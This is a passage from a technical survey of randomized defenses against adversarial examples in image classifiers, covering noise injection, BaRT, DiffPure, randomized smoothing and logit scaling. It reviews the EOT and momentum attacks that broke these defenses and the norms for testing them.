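| Adversarial, without PNI | None | 83.8% | 39.1% |
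| Adversarial, with PNI | On | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial, with PNI | Off | 85.5% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training accounts for the first 39 points, and PNI adds about 7. But the last row shows that with the noise off, the network trained with PNI is less robust than the one trained without it, so training with noise doesn't seem to have given this network better features. The gain appears only when the noise is on and can disturb the attacker's gradients. The pattern is weaker in larger networks. With 56 layers, the network trained with PNI kept 41.6% with its noise off, slightly more than the 40.1% from adversarial training alone.

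Rakin and colleagues tested their defense against PGD, FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two kinds of black-box attack, but not EOT. Expecting readers to suspect obfuscated gradients, they ran PGD for up to 100 steps and found that accuracy stopped falling after about 40, still above that of adversarial training alone. They reasoned that if noisy gradients were protecting the model, enough steps should eventually have broken the defense. But when each step uses the gradient from a single random draw of the noise, later steps can keep undoing earlier ones, so accuracy could also plateau if the noise were hiding a weakness.

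Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They adversarially trained networks with and without PNI on ImageNet and attacked both with 10-step PGD. They then repeated the attack on the PNI networks with EOT, using 25 samples per step on ResNet-50 and 5 on DeiT-S, a transformer.

| Network and budget | Without PNI, PGD | With PNI, PGD | With PNI, PGD and EOT |
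|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

PNI appears to improve robustness in every row under plain PGD, but under EOT it does worse than no noise, as did every other PNI variant that Popovic and colleagues tried. One plausible reason is that the noise also hampers the attack that generates the training examples, so the network trains on weaker ones. The clean accuracies fit this explanation, since weaker adversarial training typically reduces clean accuracy less, and ResNet-50 at the larger budget scored 82.0% on clean images with PNI and 78.1% without it.

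Jeddi and colleagues found a milder effect on CIFAR-10, where PGD with 80 EOT samples per step left PNI with 48.65% accuracy. Most of that accuracy may come from adversarial training, so showing that the noise helps requires a comparison with the same network without noise, as Popovic and colleagues did on ImageNet.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) went back to changing the input, on a much larger scale. They accepted that any single image transformation is a weak defense and asked whether many, combined at random, might make a strong one. Their defense, BaRT, applies several transformations from a large pool one after another, in random order and with random strength. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, color changes and denoising, according to *Beware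 the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020). The changes are so severe that the network has to be retrained on transformed images.

The developers' own account, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, counts 25 transformations, with up to 10 applied to each image. Every one of them failed completely when tested alone. These are the ImageNet results for the network's first choice of label:

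| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

Raff and colleagues claimed a 24-fold improvement, which is 36% divided by 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the earlier defense had almost no robustness left. The two figures also come from different networks. Still, a rise of more than 34 percentage points on ImageNet would have been remarkable. With 10 transformations, targeted attacks never succeeded.

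Raff and colleagues also tested their defense against the attacks that had broken earlier ones. They ran PGD with up to 40 EOT samples per step, and for BPDA they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, so that the attacker could take gradients through the imitation. Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, a talk on how to break such defenses, calls this the state-of-the-art attack of its time. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines, and the developers counted the computation required as part of the protection, comparing it to cryptography. But cryptographers estimate the computation required for the best known attack, and this attack turned out to be a poor one.

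### Why the learned gradients failed

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and changed only how the attacker computes gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applied 10 transformations to each image. Every attack used 40 PGD steps with EOT and a budget of 16/255.

| Gradients used by the attacker | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
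|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| BPDA with learned imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity (as if nothing had changed the image) | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

Attacks that used elaborate approximations of the transformations did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. The right-hand column gives a cleaner comparison because every transformation in it has an exact gradient. Replacing those gradients with learned approximations made the same defense look two and a half times as robust.

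Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that the imitating networks can't move pixels far enough. Each has five layers that look 2 pixels in every direction and one that looks 1 pixel, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to

5 × 2 + 1 = 11

pixels away. The images are 224 pixels wide, and cropping and enlarging an image can move its contents much farther than that. The training may also have stopped at a poor solution. In addition, the imitations learned from untouched photographs, but during an attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already distorted. And because the gradient has to pass back through ten transformations in a row, one bad imitation can spoil the whole result.

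The reasoning behind learned BPDA also has a gap, because an imitation can closely match a function's outputs without matching its gradients. NVIDIA's account assumes that if the outputs are close, the gradients should be too. But if the imitation equals the real function plus 0.01 · sin(1000x), their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, while their slopes can differ by as much as 10. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their imitations to match outputs, as the original developers had, which didn't require the slopes to match.

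### Gradient variance and a stronger attack

Randomness remains a problem even with exact gradients. To study it separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a new defense from 33 transformations, replacing operations such as rounding with smooth versions so that every transformation had a usable gradient. They tuned the strengths and probabilities of the transformations with Bayesian optimization, an automatic search that uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. They tested each candidate against a shortened version of their own new attack, so the search favored settings that resisted it.

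Plain EOT reduced this defense's accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.0% to 70.8%. Each gradient estimate comes from a few draws, and after a series of severe transformations the draws disagree strongly. For a smooth and convex problem, theory puts the error after T steps on the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ now measures the spread of the gradient estimates. The second term shrinks slowly: halving it takes four times as many steps. Images and deep networks don't meet the theory's conditions, but the formula shows why an attacker would want to reduce the spread instead of just running longer.

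Using more samples per step, the usual remedy, did not make plain EOT stronger here. In 200-step attacks, accuracy was 74.8% with 5 samples per step, 74.5% with 10 and 76.1% with 20. The loss function is probably part of the reason. EOT normally averages the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, whose slope with respect to the true label's raw score is p_y − 1. A draw where the classifier gives the true label a probability of 99.9% therefore gets a weight of 0.001, while one where it gives 10% gets 0.9. As a result, the attacker spends most of the effort on draws that already fool the classifier.

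Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the raw scores, or logits, over the draws and used a linear loss:

L = max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ − F_y

where Fⱼ is the average logit of class j. The attacker raises the strongest wrong class relative to the right one, and every draw counts equally. With this loss, more samples did help: accuracy fell from 70.7% with 5 samples to 66.6% with 10 and 62.5% with 20.

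Next, they treat the random draws as an ensemble of different networks. The attacker sees a few members and needs a perturbation that also works on the others, so methods for transferring attacks between networks might help. They tried four, and only one helped consistently. It uses the structure of residual networks, in which each block adds h(x) to its input x, so the gradient flows back both through h and through the direct "skip" connection. The attack multiplies the part through h by 0.5. This deliberately makes the gradient slightly wrong, but the estimates vary less because the skip connections carry simpler information, on which the draws agree more.

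The largest gain came from momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next ones. For each of several damping constants μ_b, the attack keeps a running total

v_b ← μ_b · v_b + sign(G)

where G is the current gradient estimate, and it moves the image along the average of these totals. Momentum lets the attacker reuse old draws. With a damping constant of 0.99, roughly the last hundred steps still matter, so 10 samples per step act somewhat like 1,000, at no extra cost. A single constant worked well only after careful tuning, whereas this method, aggregated momentum, was much less sensitive.

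The full attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Accuracy fell only to 51% without momentum, and to 23%, much more slowly, with momentum but without the new loss.

In a less prominent change, the new attack used one order of transformations for all the samples in a step, whereas plain EOT drew a new order for each sample. This change alone took plain EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, about the level that the linear loss and skip weighting reached together without momentum. Much of their apparent gain over plain EOT may therefore come from the shared order.

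### AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 and adversarial training

AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard test, did worse than plain EOT even with 10 EOT samples:

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack usually stops working on an image at the first misclassification. This makes sense for a deterministic classifier, but a random one may have misclassified the image only because of an unlucky draw, and may classify it correctly next time. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if AutoAttack had succeeded on it at least once, accuracy was still 77.3%.

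On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved on plain EOT by only 4 percentage points. The defense kept 29.9% accuracy, while an ordinary network kept none, so the transformations seem to help there, at least against the best attack tried on them. Adversarial training alone did better, at 45.3%, and combining it with the transformations gave 41.3%.

On Imagenette, the combination reached 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. They had enough compute for only 50 steps per training example, but their attack needs more than a thousand before accuracy levels off, so the network learned from weak adversarial examples. Training with the full attack might produce a robust classifier, but they thought it required too much computation to try.

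None of these numbers comes from the original BaRT. Its developers helped with implementation details but could not release their code or trained weights, and the rebuilt version omits a few transformations, including one under patent and one that was too slow. The 6.3% is also for the tuned, fully differentiable defense. The closest replica of BaRT scored 25.2%, but against a 40-step attack that lacked the later improvements.

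Imagenette has ten classes instead of ImageNet's thousand, so the 25.2% can't be compared directly with the original 36%. Having fewer classes probably favors the defender, because an untargeted attacker on ImageNet can often push an image into a closely related class.

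## How randomized defenses are tested and whether randomness adds robustness

BaRT's developers tested their defense using EOT, BPDA and almost a year of computing time, and they still overstated its robustness. An attack can fail either because the defense works or because the attack is weak, so researchers look for signs of a weak attack.

### Warning signs and testing norms

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect obfuscated gradients. None of them should occur if the attack is working properly.

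| Warning sign | Why it points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Many steps can do everything one step can, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more |
| An attack with no budget fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image, so success should be 100% |
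| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients missed | Trying 100,000 random points should not beat a directed search |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise success | Every change that a small budget allows, a large one allows too |

Several defenders in 2018 had published such results without drawing the conclusion. Against random resizing and padding, FGSM did more damage than either iterative attack, although the comparison is imperfect because the iterative attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. SAP lost more accuracy to examples made for the undefended network than to the attack on SAP itself. With thermometer encoding, an adversarially trained network kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against examples made for a different network.

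A defense can also pass all five checks even when it scores well only because the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list may not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues used EOT to remove the apparent gains from noise injection, and their paper's title says the checklist gives a false sense of security.

Defenders should also state what the attacker knows: the architecture and weights, the training method and data, and, for a randomized defense, whether the attacker knows the draws or just their distribution. Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If one defense takes ten seconds to break and an otherwise equal one takes a second, the first is no more robust. This counts against treating the computation an attack requires as part of the protection, as BaRT's developers did. A claim should also be specific enough for others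 to refute, such as 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against a white-box attacker, and defenders should ideally release their code and a trained model.

Finally, defenders should try an adaptive attack designed after the defense is complete, and design a new one if they then change the defense. Athalye and colleagues also suggest running many attacks and counting the model as robust on an image only if every attack fails. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

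### Mixup Inference

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* nevertheless reports successful attacks on all thirteen defenses that it examines. One of them, Mixup Inference, blends the image with K random images sₖ that the network assigns to other classes, and averages the raw class scores z:

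ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ)

with K = 15. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network underneath had 42.5% accuracy without the blending. The designers reported 63.4% with it against an attack that ignored the blending, and roughly 57% against an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues found the small gap suspicious, because an attack that takes the defense into account should almost always do much better than one that ignores it.

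In their code, the designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. This attack was weak because each run had been ineffective, and averaging bad perturbations is unlikely to produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole blending procedure, with new random images at each of 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, so the blending had added almost no robustness. For randomized defenses, they recommend averaging the gradients at every step. They said they hadn't needed EOT here, but the defense itself averages 15 random blends, so a gradient through it is already an average over 15 draws.

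Attacks using averaged gradients also lowered the accuracy of the defense that drops random pixels and fills them in, from 35% to 15%. An adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. With the random preprocessing removed, attacks on the remaining network could not get accuracy below 10%. Much of the little robustness that survived therefore seems to come from the network's training and would exist without randomness at test time.

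### Counting errors by a random classifier

A deterministic classifier either gets an image wrong or doesn't. A random one gets it wrong with some probability q, so whether an attack "succeeds" depends on how the tester counts. In n independent runs,

P(wrong at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

P(wrong every time) = qⁿ

The table compares these two rules over ten runs with a majority vote over 500 runs, assuming all errors go to the same wrong class.

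| Chance of error per run | At least once in 10 | All 10 | Majority of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% | About 0% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% | About 100% |
| 95% | About 100% | 60% | About 100% |

A perturbation that works 30% of the time will almost certainly count as a success if it must fool the classifier at least once in ten runs, and almost certainly as a failure if it must do so every time. Athalye and colleagues required ten errors out of ten, the hardest rule for an attack to meet, which makes their result on random resizing convincing. The "at least once" rule needs a comparison with clean images, because a classifier that errs on 5% of runs without any attack will make at least one mistake in ten runs 40% of the time.

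In the appendix to their paper, Gao and colleagues distinguish three ways for a defense to combine many runs into one answer: taking a majority vote, averaging the raw class scores, or rejecting the input unless all runs agree. They used a majority vote over 500 runs in their main experiments.

Randomness also makes it harder to choose the best of several attacks. If a tester keeps whichever perturbation fooled the classifier, part of the measured success is luck, so the tester should run that perturbation again on new random draws.

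### Attacks with EOT switched off

EOT broke so many randomized defenses that researchers came to see it as necessary for testing them. Gao and colleagues checked whether it was necessary by repeating five earlier attacks with only one gradient sample per step.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
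| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The first row covers only the cropping defense of Guo and colleagues, not their quilting or total variance minimization. The fourth defense is deterministic, but its output changes so abruptly between nearby inputs that earlier attackers averaged gradients over random nearby points.

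Gao and colleagues started from the code of the 2018 attack, whose version of SAP was flawed according to the later erratum. Unless someone had corrected the code by then, their 100% result for SAP applies to a weakened defense.

Plain PGD can succeed because taking many small steps does some averaging over the random draws. Suppose 60% of the draws push a pixel up and 40% push it down. With a step size of 0.1/255, a hundred steps move the pixel up about 60 times and down about 40 times, for a net change of 2/255. Because the image barely changes between steps, the attacker has effectively averaged over a hundred draws near the same point. With a step as large as the whole budget, the last few draws would determine where the pixel ends up. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that PGD without EOT did better with small steps, while EOT worked better with larger ones.

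This fails for some defenses, such as the earlier example with networks A and B, where the draws split evenly on which way to move each pixel.

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their results do not invalidate EOT for stronger evaluations. They also found that EOT helps against classifiers that add heavy Gaussian noise to the image. With 1,000 gradients per image, targeted PGD succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with 10 samples each, and 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one sample each. They recommended trying standard attacks first, since breaking a defense with EOT can give the impression that simpler attacks would have failed.

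The number of EOT samples matters when testing some newer defenses. *DRIFT* (2025) passes each image through a randomly chosen filter from a set of four small ones trained to have conflicting gradients. Its main adaptive tests use only 5 EOT samples per step, but using 20 lowered accuracy by another 19 percentage points on a vision transformer at the same budget. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, as the description suggests, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient without sampling by taking one gradient per filter, whereas five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

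Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, also use 5 samples per step for PGD. Their network contains simulated oscillators that start in random states. For their main result, 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they use the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers, with 20 samples. They follow several of the 2018 norms by using up to 100 PGD steps, black-box attacks and transferred examples. But AutoAttack with EOT was a much weaker attack than plain EOT against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, so the higher sample count in AutoAttack doesn't establish that the network is robust.

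### Robustness and invariance

If earlier defenses were not random enough, more randomness might seem to be the remedy. Gao and colleagues argue that this runs into a different problem. The network has to recognize images after random processing, so defenders retrain it on processed images. The better this works, the closer the network F comes to being invariant, which means that

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every random transformation t and every input x

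A fully invariant network gives the same answers as it would without the defense, so the same adversarial examples fool it.

They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Half belong to class −1 and half to class +1, and each input x comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on its class label. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to 1. The defense adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which shifts the inputs to the right and spreads them out. Retraining corrects for the shift by moving the decision threshold from 0 to 1, and a vote over many draws cancels the effect of the added spread.

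| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, as a share of inputs correct before | Correct under attack, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, old threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, new threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| New threshold and voting | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column. It rises when the defense is added and falls back as the classifier regains its accuracy, and they prove that this trade-off holds throughout their model. The last column, calculated from their formulas, shows robust accuracy as ordinarily defined, and it doesn't change. The defended classifier looks more robust only because it gets more inputs wrong before the attack begins. With a smaller budget of 0.5, adding the shift and keeping the old threshold reduces the share of all inputs that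 stay correct from 69.1% to 60.9%.

Experiments on real images show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to a network that had not been trained with it. A targeted attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was 14.7%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining the network with noise raised clean accuracy to 77.9%, but also raised the attack's success rate to 29.5%.

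However, heavier noise still helped after retraining. As the standard deviation rose from 0.12 to 1.0, attack success fell from 63.1% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.7%. Some resistance therefore remained, at least against this 100-step attack with 20 EOT samples. That resistance could come from the random draws at test time or from what the network learned by training on noise.

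### Repeated tries and fixed seeds

One way to separate these explanations is to fix the random seed, so that the defense uses the same noise on every run. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, did this for three defenses. They first pointed out that fresh randomness has a cost of its own. If a classifier gets an input right with probability p on each try, it gets it right N times in a row with probability

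pᴺ

For p = 0.9 and ten tries, that is 0.35. With a fixed seed, all ten answers are the same, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the input. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of resubmitting to a randomized defense the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. It matters most when an attacker can retry easily and needs only one error, as when someone repeatedly uploads a banned file to a filter.

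They then ran PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of each defense on CIFAR-10. For classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an image, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five copies. For a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, the two versions had nearly identical robustness.

The exception was DiffPure, a form of diffusion purification that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. The random version kept 88% accuracy and the fixed-seed version 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the random version.

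Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The three-pattern result suggests that randomness is not the real source of the remaining 21 percentage points. An attacker can easily average over three known patterns, so three patterns should protect far less than unlimited fresh noise. More likely, the attack worked poorly whenever the noise changed between steps, in which case 88% overstates DiffPure's robustness.

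Gao and colleagues had similar doubts about DiffPure's original tests, which used 100 PGD steps and 20–30 EOT samples. They also noted that DiffPure's designers had not looked for adversarial images that the diffusion model would leave intact. Gao and colleagues could not run a full test because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

Later figures for DiffPure are lower. Habibi and colleagues quote 71.3% on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, *DRIFT* reports 65.4% against PGD that ignores the purification and 36.4% against PGD with EOT. Even 36.4% may be too high, since attacks on purification depend heavily on accurate gradients, as Du and colleagues found with another purification defense.

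### Certificates and query attacks

Randomness has a firmer role in randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes a vote. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a 90% to 10% vote, R is 0.64. This is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented.

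The proof needs the noise, but it applies to the vote over all possible noise, which is fixed for each image. The random draws only estimate that vote. The changes the proof guarantees against are also small. *DRIFT* quotes certified accuracies on ImageNet of 56% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image, shifts each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level.

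Randomness can also slow down attackers who have no access to gradients. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, found no evidence that random preprocessing other than smoothing works in the white-box setting. But they agree that it makes attacks harder for someone who can only query the model, because noise in the outputs hides the effect of small changes to the input.

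*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defense for this setting that multiplies all the network's raw class scores by one random positive number m, drawn anew for every query. This keeps the ranking of the classes the same, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the attacker can't tell whether a score changed because of the altered pixels or because of m. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a strong query attack succeeded on every image without the defense and on 43% with m between 0.5 and 1,000.

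They also tested a form of EOT in which the attacker repeats each query and averages the scores. With m between 0.5 and 10, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with one query per step, 55% with 10, and 74% with 100. Success rose only slightly when they raised the total number of queries from 5,000 to 10,000, which they take as a sign of genuine robustness. But the defense never changes a label, so the defended network has the same adversarial examples as the undefended one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it does little against attackers who look only at labels.

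An attacker who sees the scaled scores may not need to average either, because dividing the scores from a single query by the largest one cancels m. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 12, 6 and 3 when m is 3, and dividing either set by its largest score gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25.
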